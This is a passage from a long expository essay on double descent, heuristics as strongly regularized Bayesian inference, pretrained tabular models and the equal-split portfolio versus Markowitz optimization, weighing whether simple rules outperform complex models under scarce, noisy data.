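This pattern is called double descent. Small weights help because they make the function smoother, so it does not swing wildly between the training examples. Belkin and colleagues show this by fitting ten points with two models, one with 40 features and one with 4,000. Both passed through all ten points, but the larger model's curve was visibly smoother, and the overall size of its weights was 159, compared with 695 for the smaller model.

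They found the same pattern in small neural networks and in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) cites work by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues in which the error also fell, rose and fell again as a single network trained for longer.

These findings refute the assumption that variance must keep rising as a model gains parameters, but the division of error into bias, variance and noise still holds because it is algebra. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes double descent mainly to variance, which can grow very large near the point where a model fits its training data exactly, then fall again if the training procedure picks a suitable solution. It also cautions that larger models do not always predict better.

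The effect also occurs outside neural networks. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) reproduces it in linear regression, where gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, finds the smallest weights that fit the data. In that example, this means it prefers polynomials of low degree. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, also reproduces the effect with simple linear models. He argues that a method does not need hard limits on what it can learn if it has a soft preference among the solutions that fit.

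Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, traces part of the surprise to the setting behind the classical intuitions, in which a model predicts new outcomes for the same inputs it was trained on. A model that fits its training data exactly is bound to do poorly in that setting because it repeats the noise in the old outcomes, but it may do well on new inputs.

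A large model is not always past the peak, either. Belkin and colleagues found that a network choosing among several classes fits its training data exactly when it has roughly as many parameters as the number of examples multiplied by the number of classes. For ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in a thousand classes, that would be around a billion parameters, more than many networks then in use had. They concluded that the U-shaped curve was the better guide in such cases.

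### Why counting parameters misleads

A model's number of parameters is a poor guide to how flexibly it can fit data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have one parameter, α. With a suitably large α, the wave oscillates fast enough to sort arbitrarily many well-chosen points into two groups in any way. By the standard measure, this one-parameter family is infinitely flexible.

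*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) uses a measure that tracks variance more closely, called the effective number of parameters. It applies to methods whose predictions are weighted sums of the outcomes in the training data. It equals the sum of the squared weights behind a typical new prediction, multiplied by the number of training cases. The mean of n observations gives each a weight of 1/n, so its effective number is 1. Nearest neighbour puts a weight of 1 on the most similar case and 0 on the rest, so its effective number is n, even though it fits no parameters.

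Curth and her colleagues applied this measure to decision trees, to boosting (a way of combining many small models) and to the random-feature model from the digits experiment. The effective number never rose after the peak in error, and plotting error against it turned the double descent back into a U. The random forests show how the illusion can arise, because two changes with opposite effects on variance both count as extra size. Belkin and colleagues first let each tree grow more leaves, which makes it more flexible and raises variance. Once the trees fitted the training data perfectly, they averaged more trees instead, which makes the predictions steadier and lowers variance.

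The classical picture therefore still holds for those methods, but Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the analysis does not cover deep learning. A 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues makes it hard to extend that picture to deep networks. They replaced the labels on a set of training images with random ones, which left no pattern to learn, and standard networks still fitted them almost perfectly. The same networks predicted well on new images when trained with the true labels, so their success cannot be due to an inability to fit random labels.

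The usual explanation is that training steers a network towards the simplest of the many solutions that fit, where "simplest" may mean the smallest weights, the smoothest function or the shortest description. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this is incomplete. A classical theorem shows that if a class of models can fit only a limited range of patterns, its error on a large enough training set reliably indicates its error on new cases. They know of no comparable theorem about single models, and how simple a single model is also depends on the language used to describe it. So the claim that simple solutions predict well is an assumption about the data, which may hold in some fields but not others. They cite work by Damien Teney and colleagues which found that the simplicity preference of a common type of network is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuited to data in tables,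 such as the tables of cues used in all the heuristics contests.

A low-variance model can be completely illegible, which matters for premise 2. In the digits experiment, the most accurate model was the limiting case with infinitely many features. It was also the smoothest, and in that sense the simplest, but a person could not follow its calculation at all.

### Two kinds of parsimony

Gigerenzer and fourteen co-authors have since presented a more qualified view in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025), a review of whether scientists should still prefer simple models. The review distinguishes two kinds of simplicity that are often confused. A model is parsimonious by constraints if it is compatible with few patterns of data, and parsimonious by components if it has few meaningful parts, such as causes or variables. Quantum electrodynamics has many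 theoretical components but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is complex by components and parsimonious by constraints. Variance depends on the constraints. The number of components matters more for whether people can understand a model, though Dubova and colleagues call it an unreliable guide even to that.

They conclude that simplifying a model improves its accuracy when the simplifying assumptions are sound and reduces it when they are wrong. For example, assuming that an untested drug does nothing may improve predictions if most new drugs do nothing, but assuming that aspirin has no side effects would make predictions worse. They see little evidence that complex models beat simple ones at predicting whether offenders will reoffend or how the lives of disadvantaged families will turn out. They also hold that a simple model is not always best for small, noisy data sets, since very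 flexible models can do surprisingly well on them. By contrast, Gigerenzer and Brighton had named small samples and noise in 2009 as the conditions that favour heuristics.

An illustration in the review extends the temperature example by fitting polynomials of degrees 1, 3, 20 and 1,000 to data from a curve of degree 3. The polynomials of degrees 3 and 1,000 both predict well. Gigerenzer and Brighton had stopped at degree 12, but a polynomial needs degree 29 to fit 30 observations exactly, so their results did not reach the peak in prediction error or the fall after it. Dubova and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how well such flexible models predict in entirely new settings.

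They recommend treating simplicity and complexity as complementary, for example by starting with a complex model and then compressing it. In several studies they cite, simple models made this way were as accurate as the complex originals, while simple models trained directly on the data captured less of the useful structure. Psychologists have already used this approach on the Moral Machine data, which contains about 40 million decisions by people on moral dilemmas. They first fitted a complex machine-learning model to the decisions, then used it to improve a simpler theory of moral judgment.

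## Is ignoring information ever best?

The shop manager who averaged her guess with the mean of four deliveries can do slightly better by choosing the proportions. Let w be the share of the weight that she puts on the mean. The guess has a squared bias of 16 and the mean has a variance of 25, so:

expected squared error = 16(1 − w)² + 25w²

The error is smallest, at about 9.8, when w = 16/(16 + 25), or about 0.39. The error is 10.25 for an even split, 16 for the guess alone and 25 for the mean alone.

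In general, the best weight for the data is the guess's squared bias divided by the sum of that squared bias and the data's variance. This weight is above zero unless the guess is exactly right, so she should give the data some weight however small her sample is. Even a single delivery, with a variance of 100, should get 14% of the weight, which lowers the error from 16 to 13.8.

If the same is true of tallying and take-the-best, premise 2 is doubtful. These rules would then have beaten regression only because regression relied too heavily on small samples, and a method that weighted the data properly would beat both the rules and regression.

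### Tallying as an infinitely strong prior

A prior is what a method assumes before any data are used. Bayesian inference combines the prior with the data according to the rules of probability, and the stronger the prior, the less the data affect the result. The manager's guess can serve as the centre of a prior, and her confidence in the guess can set the prior's strength. If she is infinitely confident, w is zero and no number of deliveries will change her estimate. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) proves that tallying and take-the-best are limiting cases of Bayesian inference, reached when the prior is infinitely strong.

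Their starting point is ridge regression, which chooses the cue weights that minimize:

(sum of squared errors on past cases) + θ × (sum of squared weights)

When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ pulls the weights closer to zero. The penalty is equivalent to a prior in which each weight comes from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation η. Here θ = σ²/η², where σ² is the variance of the noise, so a small η means a strong prior.

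Dawes's version of tallying assumes we know which way each cue points. Parpart and her colleagues' half-ridge model builds this assumption into ridge regression by cutting the bell curve in half, so that a cue known to favour an option can only have a positive weight. As η approaches zero, all the weights shrink towards zero. This doesn't affect the decisions, because halving every weight never changes which option has the higher total. Only the ratios between the weights matter, and the proof shows that these converge to one.

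They converge because the data's effect on the weights shrinks faster than the prior's as η gets smaller. The average of the half bell curve is about 0.8η, while the data add an amount roughly proportional to η². Making η ten times smaller therefore cuts the prior's contribution to a tenth and the data's to about a hundredth. Eventually every weight is close to 0.8η regardless of the data, so the weighted sum becomes tallying, which uses equal weights.

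Suppose that two unrelated cues both count in favour, and that ordinary regression on a small sample gives them weights of 3 and 1, each with a standard error of 1. The half-ridge model gives these ratios:

| η | Ratio of the first weight to the second |
|---|---|
| Very large | 2.3 |
| 1 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 |

The ratio starts below 3 because ruling out negative values raises the estimate for the weaker cue.

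Take-the-best needs a different prior because it uses the strength of each cue but ignores how the cues are related. Parpart and her colleagues make one copy of the outcome for each cue and predict every copy from all the cues. The prior shrinks all the weights except those connecting each cue to its own copy. With no shrinkage, every copy gives the same answer as ordinary regression. With infinite shrinkage, each copy is predicted only by its own cue, whose weight is (R − W)/(R + W), or twice its validity minus one. A cue with a validity of 5/6 gets a weight of 2/3. Choosing the option favoured by the copy with the strongest prediction is then the same as take-the-best, and counting how many copies favour each option is the same as tallying.

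### The twenty data sets again

Parpart and her colleagues tried about twenty strengths of prior on the data sets from the 1999 contest. They trained each model on 10, 20 or 115 comparisons (two data sets were too small for 115) and repeated every test 1,000 times. In the half-ridge model, some intermediate strength beat tallying on every data set at every training size.

Regression, at the other end of the scale, also beat tallying at every training size. The model was given the correct direction of each cue from the full data set, so unlike ordinary regression, it could not give a cue the wrong sign. Much of regression's poor performance in the earlier contests therefore seems to have come from getting cue directions wrong.

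The less-is-more effects came back when the models had to learn the directions from 10 or 20 comparisons. Tallying beat ordinary regression on 11 of the 20 data sets, and take-the-best beat it on 18. An intermediate prior still did better than either extreme. The main text reports this for all 20 data sets, but the appendix says only "usually" for take-the-best.

In the main tests, the training and test comparisons came from the same objects, as in the work of Chater and colleagues. When Parpart and colleagues instead trained the models on a sample of the objects, every model lost a few percentage points, with regression losing the most, but the prior strength that worked best stayed about the same.

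A more serious limitation is that the best strength for each data set was chosen by its test score. Someone with ten past comparisons would have to choose a strength without seeing those scores. The results show that a better method than tallying existed for every data set, but they don't show that a person could have picked it in advance. But the best strength hardly changed with the size of the training sample, so a person could learn it once for each domain from experience.

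Ignoring information can also tie for best. *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2021) reviews two conditions under which this happens. The first is that each cue's true weight is larger than all the later weights combined, as with weights of 4, 2 and 1. The later cues can then never overturn the first one that separates the options, so take-the-best makes the same choices as the full weighted sum. The second condition, cumulative dominance, depends on a running count of the cues that favour each option, from the first cue to the last. If one option is never behind in this count and is sometimes ahead, it wins under any weights that decrease from cue to cue, and both take-the-best and tallying choose it.

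The two cities in the earlier example don't meet this condition, because City A leads after two cues and City B leads after four. But Özgür Şimşek found both conditions fairly common in real decision problems, which may partly explain why the methods in the contests had such similar scores.

### When the prior is wrong

Defenders of heuristics can reply that the manager doesn't know her bias. If she did, she would correct her guess and wouldn't need data. The best blend depends on two numbers she has to estimate, and she may estimate them badly.

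With four deliveries, any weight on the mean between zero and 0.78 beats the guess alone. But if she trusts her guess too little and gives the mean a weight of 0.9, her error is about 20, and she would have done better to ignore the data. She can also trust her guess too much. If it is off by 10 minutes and she still gives the mean a weight of 0.39, her error is 41, compared with 25 for the mean alone.

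Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, give an exact condition for when a prior is better than none. Write δ for the error of the guess, τ for the standard deviation the manager attaches to it, σ for the spread of single deliveries, and n for their number. Blending beats the mean alone if:

n(δ² − 2τ²) < σ²

If her guess is off by no more than about 1.4 times τ, the left side is never positive, so blending helps at every sample size. With δ = 4 and an overconfident τ of 2, it helps for up to 12 deliveries. With τ = 0, she ignores the data completely and the condition becomes n < 100/16, which gives the crossing between six and seven deliveries found earlier.

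A method can also estimate the right strength from the data. Charles Stein and Willard James proved in 1961 that this kind of shrinkage has a lower expected error than using no prior, whatever the true values are, as long as the method estimates several quantities at once. The version that Zou and Liu use needs at least five quantities and uncorrelated cues. The proof only compares shrinkage with using no prior, so a fixed rule that happens to suit the problem may still do better.

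A fixed rule also needs no tuning, and *Robust Priors for Regularized Regression* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love, 2021) shows how regression can keep most of that advantage. Ridge regression pulls weights towards zero, which is an odd assumption about cues that someone chose because they seemed relevant. The researchers instead pulled the weights towards those of tallying or take-the-best. They first fitted the heuristic to 50 training comparisons, then ran a regression with a penalty for departing from it. On the same twenty data sets, ridge regression did badly when the penalty was too large, while the new models stayed accurate at every penalty because at worst they turned into a sensible heuristic. Pulling the weights towards a scrambled regression solution did not work, so the benefit depended on using the heuristic as the target.

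On this view, heuristics are a useful starting point, but data should be able to override them.

Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, defends stopping early on different grounds. He considers an agent that is unsure how reliable its own evidence is. He proves that if very large errors in reliability are likely enough, the agent's best policy is to stop after a finite number of cues, and that under a further condition this policy always agrees with take-the-best. However, "best" here means minimizing expected free energy, which in his model includes a penalty for becoming more committed to a view of one's own reliability. An agent that cared only about accuracy would not face that penalty, so the theorem doesn't contradict Parpart's.

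Bogdan also tested seven language models on questions without settled answers, such as open-ended dilemmas and forecasts of one-off events. Longer written reasoning lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points, although the two weakest models showed either no such effect or the reverse. Accuracy did not fall comparably on control questions with definite answers. This is a less-is-more effect in machines, since the extra reasoning used no new information. It shows that these models misuse extra steps on some questions, but not that a better reasoner would. Accuracy on an open-ended dilemma also depends on what the scorer counts as a good answer.

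### Asking a language model for the prior

Statisticians have traditionally asked human experts for priors, but experts can be overconfident. Zou and Liu tested whether a language model could replace them. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite how strongly each feature should affect an outcome, such as the price of a house, and used the answers as the centre of a prior for regression on 20 cases.

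Compared with the best prior centred on zero, this clearly helped on one of four benchmarks, cutting the typical error by 5.8%, helped marginally on two, and hurt on the fourth. In a further test on 18 problems, it helped on six and hurt on four. Asking a model 20 times and averaging the answers was no better than asking once, because the answers shared nearly all of their errors. When Zou and Liu replaced the feature names with numbers, Claude returned the same uninformative prior every time, so any benefit came from the names' meanings.

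Much of the models' error arose because their outputs described how each feature relates to the outcome by itself, whereas a regression weight describes the feature's effect when the other features stay fixed. Cue validity also leaves out the relations between cues.

### Learning heuristics from practice

A machine can also get its prior by practising on many related problems, which is called meta-learning. Binz and his colleagues trained a small neural network on a long series of artificial comparison tasks. Each task had two options, four cues and new random cue weights, and the network made ten choices with feedback after each. Training changed the network's parameters only between tasks. Within a task, it had to work out suitable cue weights from the feedback, so any general knowledge it used came from earlier tasks.

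They trained it in three environments:

- When the cues always appeared in order of importance, the network came to rely on one cue.
- When every cue pointed in a positive direction, it weighted the cues about equally.
- When it had neither kind of help, it used different weights for different cues.

The second result matches the half-ridge proof, in which known directions and a strong prior lead to tallying. But the two heuristics appeared fully only when Binz and his colleagues also penalized the network for the amount of information needed to describe it. Without this penalty, the network tended towards the heuristics in the first few trials of a task, then moved to weighted combinations as it received feedback. It kept using a simple rule only when complexity was penalized, which supports the older defence of heuristics, as a way to save effort, more than the claim that extra information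 does harm.

Binz and his colleagues also tested people. In their first experiment, 28 students predicted the winners of sports contests between aliens from four numerical attributes, listed in order of importance. The students were right 68% of the time, about as often as a rule that used only the top attribute. Across three experiments, the great majority of participants used a heuristic when the model predicted that they would.

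### Pretrained models for small tables

TabPFN applies meta-learning on a much larger scale. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, but it reads tables instead of text. A program generates millions of artificial tables from random causal models, and the network learns to predict missing outcomes in them. The user then gives it a real table with known outcomes and some new rows, and it predicts the new outcomes in a single pass, without changing its parameters. Its prior consists of the patterns that were common in the artificial tables.

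*TabPFN* (2025), which explains the model to statisticians, interprets this as approximate Bayesian inference. It reports that TabPFN sometimes beats LASSO, a regression method that sets many weights to zero, even on data that satisfy LASSO's assumptions. The first version handled tables of up to 1,000 rows. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report on the current version by its developer, Prior Labs, says the limit is now a million rows and the model outperforms all others on TabArena, a standard benchmark for tabular data.

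These are good conditions for testing whether learned priors have replaced heuristics, since TabPFN is meant to do well where data are scarce. It did well on loans in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), which compares methods as the amount of data shrinks. With 130 loans in all, TabPFN-3 explained 45% of the variation in the share of a defaulted loan that the lender would lose. CatBoost, a leading method that combines many decision trees, explained 33%, and linear regression explained 17%. TabPFN-3 had a smaller lead in predicting which borrowers would default at 750 loans, and the results for the smallest samples were too noisy to rank the methods. TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers better than logistic regression did, but it underestimated the average default rate on all 14 data sets in the full benchmark, while logistic regression had almost no average bias.

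With even fewer cases, the results are mixed. *When Does Small Data Work?* (AlOtaibi, Eltahir and AlSubaie, 2026) classified the state of crowds from as few as 16 labelled examples. TabPFN-3 beat tuned decision-tree methods at judging how dense a crowd was in laboratory recordings, and roughly matched them at recognizing how people were moving. On noisier recordings from a festival in Lyon, a plain linear model did best with the fewest labels.

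Zou and Liu's tests included an earlier version of TabPFN. The table shows the typical prediction error after 20 training cases. The first column of results gives the error for the best of three regressions with priors centred on zero.

| Data | Prior centred on zero | Prior from a language model | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing, partly simulated | 0.714 | 0.691 | 0.756 |
| Diabetes | 0.852 | 0.846 | 0.878 |
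| New York housing, 2026 | 1.074 | 1.011 | 1.085 |
| California housing, real | 1.726 | 2.162 | 0.817 |

TabPFN came last narrowly on three of the four and won by a wide margin on the other. The regressions had some help because Zou and Liu gave them the true noise level, which TabPFN had to infer. On the real California data, a few extreme cases caused most of the regressions' error. Without those cases, the error of the best zero-centred regression fell from 1.73 to 0.72, so TabPFN's large win there came mostly from handling unusual houses better.

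Larger samples give TabPFN less of an advantage. Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026), in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, found that version 2.5 beat the best conventional method on only two of 12 medical tasks, and most differences were small. Their data sets had between 788 and 139,528 patients, so they provide little evidence about tiny samples. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites evaluations across 142 data sets in which pretrained table models were strongest on small and medium-sized tables whose new cases resembled the old ones. When the data changed over time or came from different groups, other methods were as good or better.

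None of these studies tested take-the-best or tallying, so they don't show how TabPFN would score in the 1999 contest. The loan results suggest that learned priors now outperform simple methods when there are about a hundred cases or more and the future resembles the past. With 10 or 20 cases, simple methods are still competitive. But the simple methods that were competitive with TabPFN were mostly linear models that used all the cues, and the most successful of them estimated their weights conservatively.

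This undermines the first half of premise 2. Simple rules predict well on small samples when their built-in assumptions suit the problem, for example that every cue matters about equally. But a model doesn't have to be simple to have such assumptions built in. The TabPFN-3 classifier gets them from training on millions of artificial tables, and it has 53 million parameters, far too many for a person to follow.

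## Optimizing with uncertain estimates: the equal-split portfolio

According to premise 3, the conditions in which simple rules win also hold where people use capable AI. One such condition is that the optimizer works from noisy estimates. Investors face this whenever they divide money among assets, because past returns are a poor guide to future ones. A faster computer doesn't help much, because it can't provide more decades of market data.

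### Choosing a portfolio by formula

In 1952, the American economist Harry Markowitz worked out how to divide money among risky assets for an investor who cares only about the average return and its variance. His method is called mean-variance optimization. It needs each asset's expected excess return, meaning its return above that of a safe investment, as well as the variances of the returns and the covariances between them. Write μ for the list of expected excess returns, Σ for the table of variances and covariances, and γ for the investor's dislike of risk. The best amounts x to invest maximize:

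x′μ − (γ/2) x′Σx

The solution is x = (1/γ) Σ⁻¹μ. If the assets are uncorrelated, the amount invested in each is proportional to its expected excess return divided by its variance.

The equal-split rule, or 1/N, puts the same share of the money into each of N assets and uses no data on returns. It is much older than Markowitz's formula. A fourth-century rabbi advised people to keep a third of their wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third at hand.

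Investors often compare portfolios by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average excess return divided by the volatility (the standard deviation of returns). Suppose two uncorrelated assets each have a true expected excess return of 6% a year and a volatility of 20%. Either asset alone has a Sharpe ratio of 6/20 = 0.30. An equal split has the same expected return but a volatility of only 20/√2 = 14.1%, so its Sharpe ratio is 0.42, the highest any split can achieve.

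An investor who doesn't know the true returns has to estimate them. Ten years of data leave a standard error of 20/√10 = 6.3 percentage points on each average, so estimates of 12% and 0% are plausible, since a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about 18% of the time. Given these estimates, the formula puts all the money into the first asset, which looks better only because of estimation error. The investor expects a Sharpe ratio of 0.60, but the true ratio is 0.30.

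Pulling both estimates halfway towards their average of 6% would give 9% and 3%. The formula would then divide the money 75 to 25, giving a true Sharpe ratio of 0.38. Cutting the standard error to one percentage point by collecting more data would take 400 years.

The example favours the equal split because the two assets really are the same. If the true returns were 12% and 0%, the formula would achieve its 0.60, while the equal split would still achieve 0.42.

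Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, described how the formula tends to magnify errors in its inputs, and warned that it could do worse than equal weights if investors applied it without constraints. The errors are more dangerous when assets are correlated. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, give an example with two assets that both have a true return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99. If the investor estimates the first return at 9%, the formula puts 635% of the money into the first asset and −535% into the second. A negative holding means selling the asset short, which is borrowing it and selling it in the hope of buying it back at a lower price. Because the assets move almost together, the imaginary one-point advantage looks like a nearly riskless profit.

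### Fourteen methods against the equal split

The published version of that paper, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009), became the standard evidence for the equal split. The paper compares this rule with 14 optimizing models on seven sets of monthly returns, including those of ten American industries and the stock markets of eight countries. Each month, a program estimated each model's inputs from the previous 120 months, chose a portfolio, and recorded its return in the following month.

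DeMiguel and his colleagues used three measures: the Sharpe ratio, the amount of trading each strategy required, and the certainty-equivalent return (the safe return an investor would accept in place of the risky portfolio). None of the 14 models was consistently better than the equal split on any of the three. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios from the 2006 draft for the plain Markowitz formula. "With hindsight" means the formula used the whole history, including the months it was scored on.

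| Assets | Formula with hindsight | Formula on past 120 months | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors and the US market | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Eight countries and a world index | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US stocks grouped by size and value, plus four factor portfolios | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The large gap between the first two columns comes from estimation error. In the international data, the formula's allocation to the US index ranged from about −105,000% to +32,000% of the investor's money.

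Several of the 14 models were meant to control this error. One pulled the estimated returns towards a common value, but not far enough, and it did only slightly better than the plain formula. The better ones ignored expected returns, chose the portfolio with the lowest variance, and banned short selling. In the draft, a model of this kind had a higher Sharpe ratio than the equal split on four of six data sets, though the difference was statistically significant on only one. The most useful simplification was therefore to ignore the noisiest inputs and keep the others. DeMiguel and colleagues say they do not advocate the equal split as a strategy and use it only as a benchmark.

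### How much data the optimizer needs

They also calculated how long a history the plain formula needs before it can be expected to beat the equal split. In the simplest case, the investor knows the covariances and has to estimate only the average returns. The equal split then does better on average if:

N/M > S² − E²

Here M is the number of months of data, S is the monthly Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio, and E is that of the equal split. The left side is the loss from estimation error, which rises with the number of returns to estimate and falls with the number of months. The right side reflects how much a perfectly informed investor would gain by optimizing. In the two-asset example the right side is zero, so the formula would not beat the equal split with any amount of data.

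For the US stock market, DeMiguel and his colleagues set S to 0.15 and E to 0.12. With 25 assets, the formula gives 25/(0.0225 − 0.0144), or about 3,100 months. Their full calculation, which allows for errors in the covariances too, gives about 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. Investors commonly use 60 or 120 months of data.

Gigerenzer has popularized the 500-year figure, but it depends heavily on the assumed Sharpe ratios. If S is 0.40 and E is 0.20, the formula gives only a little over 200 months for 25 assets.

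The equal split is hard to beat partly because it is often nearly optimal. Like tallying, it does well where its built-in assumptions are nearly right. In one set of simulated markets, where a single common factor drove all returns, the best possible Sharpe ratio was 0.148 and an equal split of 50 assets reached 0.147. When the researchers made each asset's own random movements much larger, the ratio for an equal split of ten assets fell from 0.136 to 0.084, and the plain formula overtook it with 360 months of data. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, prove that in a market with one common factor and otherwise diversifiable risks, the equal split becomes optimal as the number of assets grows.

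### Better inputs, constraints and blends

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blamed the poor results on the inputs, arguing that no sensible investor would use the average of the last five or ten years as a forecast. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, repeats their example of February 2009, when American shares had lost an average of 5.66% a year over the preceding 60 months and a major bond index had returned about 3% a year. Anyone who projected those figures forward would see no reason to own shares. Kritzman and his colleagues found that optimized portfolios beat the equal split when the forecasts came from longer histories, or even from made-up but plausible assumptions. In a 2025 restatement published by the financial firm State Street, they add that the equal split treats all information about returns and risks as worthless.

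Their objection is fair, but researchers who know how markets turned out may find it easy to choose assumptions that would have worked. Collins cites a 2018 study by Hsu and colleagues that corrected for data snooping, the practice of trying many methods on the same history and reporting the winners. After the correction, most of the reported advantage of optimized portfolios disappeared. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) shows that investors with modest forecasting ability benefit substantially from optimizing. The question is then whether a given investor has that ability.

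The 0.99 example shows why constraints help. With short selling banned, the formula puts all the money into the first asset. That portfolio's true Sharpe ratio is 0.400, compared with 0.401 for the equal split and 0.31 for the unconstrained portfolio. The ban is a form of shrinkage because it has the same mathematical effect as raising the estimated return of any asset the formula would otherwise sell short.

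Investors can also blend the two approaches. A method by Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou gives the optimized portfolio a weight of b/(b + v), where b measures how far the equal split is from the best portfolio and v measures the error in the optimized one. This is the same formula as the shop manager's, and the investor also has to estimate b and v.

Which inputs to ignore depends on the market. Curran, O'Sullivan and Zalla (2022), in *Can Volatility Solve the Naive Portfolio Puzzle?*, mostly ignored expected returns and used 14 statistical models to improve the estimates of variances and covariances. Sharpe ratios were 30% higher than for the equal split, averaged over their strategies, models and six data sets. *Optimal and naive diversification in an emerging market* reports that in mainland China's stock market from 1996 to 2016, strategies that only minimized variance failed to beat the equal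 split, while some that also estimated returns succeeded, probably because more shares were mispriced there. After trading costs, only the versions without short selling kept their advantage.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the original contest with data up to 2023 and subtracted trading costs. Again, no strategy beat the equal split on every data set, but more strategies than in 2009 beat it on some. On the stocks grouped by size and value with four factors, the plain formula had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 and the equal split had 0.19. On the industry data, the plain formula had 0.06 and the equal split had 0.22. An investor who could tell these cases apart in advance would gain a lot by optimizing. A blend of the equal split and the minimum-variance portfolio clearly won on two data sets but lost money on a third.

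### Twelve months of data and 12,000 features

The equal split avoids estimation, but some financial economists have recently argued for far more complex models. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou claim in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024) that models with more parameters than observations predict stock market returns better than simple ones. In their most striking test, they turned 15 economic indicators into 12,000 random wave-like features, like those in the digits experiment on double descent. They fitted a regression on just 12 months of returns to forecast the next month's return. An investor who bought more of the market when the forecast was higher would have done well. *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere* (2022), an earlier paper by the same three economists, reported similar gains in every asset class they studied.

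Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, showed that when the regression has more features than observations, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the training data. Months whose indicators resemble today's get more weight. Most of the indicators change slowly, so in a 12-month window the most similar months are nearly always the latest ones. The forecast is therefore high when the market has recently risen, which makes trading on it a momentum strategy. When the indicators fluctuate more, all the months look less similar to the present, and the strategy takes smaller positions.

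Nagel imitated it with a formula that fits in a spreadsheet. He multiplied the last 12 monthly returns by weights that decline steadily from 12/78 to 1/78, added up the results, and divided the total by the average variance of the indicators. Relative to its risk, this rule performed slightly better than the strategy with 12,000 features. Controlling for the rule removed about two thirds of the complex strategy's abnormal return, and the rest was not statistically significant.

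He also altered the returns so that rises tended to be followed by falls. A method that learned from its data should have switched to selling after rises, but the regression still followed momentum and lost money. It had done well on the real data because momentum happened to be profitable, mostly before the 1970s.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, compared the model with an even simpler forecast, the average of the last 12 months. The complex model's error showed double descent but never fell below that of the average. They explain that the second descent can occur even if the features predict nothing. In an idealized case, c useless features per observation add σ²/(c − 1) to the expected squared error, where σ² is the variance of the noise. Two features per observation double the unavoidable error, while a thousand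 raise it by only 0.1%. The error falls again because the features' influence fades, leaving only the average.

When Guo and colleagues used the data to set how strongly to shrink the weights, the model's 12,000 features typically had an effective number of parameters of about 2.5. Like the best model in the digits experiment, this model had low variance but was impossible for a person to follow. Guo and colleagues also paired the returns with indicators from the wrong dates. The real indicators gave a lower Sharpe ratio than about two thirds of the mismatched ones.

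Malamud and Kelly (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that such criticisms have little bearing on their theory or findings, and that nominal and effective complexity play different roles. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) adds that returns may be more predictable than any model can show with limited data, and offers a way to estimate a lower bound. This is a reasonable warning against concluding that returns are unpredictable, but it doesn't help an investor who has only limited data. Nagel's reversal test also makes it hard to believe that the 12-month model had learned a real pattern.

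Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, takes a position between the two sides. He proves that, outside some special cases, a random-feature model with enough shrinkage on its weights can beat a forecast that ignores the features. Weaker signals require more shrinkage. If the relationship between indicators and returns drifts, the signal must be stronger for the model to be worth using. His trading strategy, which used the minimum required shrinkage, did better than a simple rule that bets on short-term reversals.

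Such changes can hurt simple averages too. From 1931 to 1974, an investor who set the size of her position by the 12-month average would have had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.52, against 0.46 for holding the market. From 1975 to 2020, her ratio would have been 0.35, against 0.56 for holding the market.

### Noisy inputs and human judgment

These results support premise 3 for problems where an AI system must estimate many quantities from a short and noisy history. If only 120 months of data exist, a more capable system has no more data to use. It might find better predictors, or recognize that its estimates are too uncertain to act on, but searching harder for the best portfolio under the same bad estimates would not help. The premise gets no support from portfolios where a system can collect millions of relevant observations or where the signal is strong. Even with scarce data, many of the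 remedies that worked, such as shrinkage and a ban on short selling, limited how far the system could act on its estimates and did not require anyone to understand its calculations.

The contests are weak evidence of how well people invest. A program applied the equal split to assets that researchers had selected, and rebalanced every month. An investor has to choose the assets herself, and the rule doesn't cover that choice. As Collins points out, someone with two bonds and three stocks could set N to two and put 50% of her money into stocks, or set N to five and put in 60%. Gigerenzer himself lists the size of N, the kind of stocks and the timing of rebalancing as open questions.

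He also likes to tell how Markowitz ignored his own formula when saving for retirement and split his money equally between stocks and bonds. Markowitz explained that he would feel stupid if stocks soared and he had none, or if they crashed and he had put everything into them. He was trying to avoid regret, and did not claim that his hunch would predict returns better than his formula.

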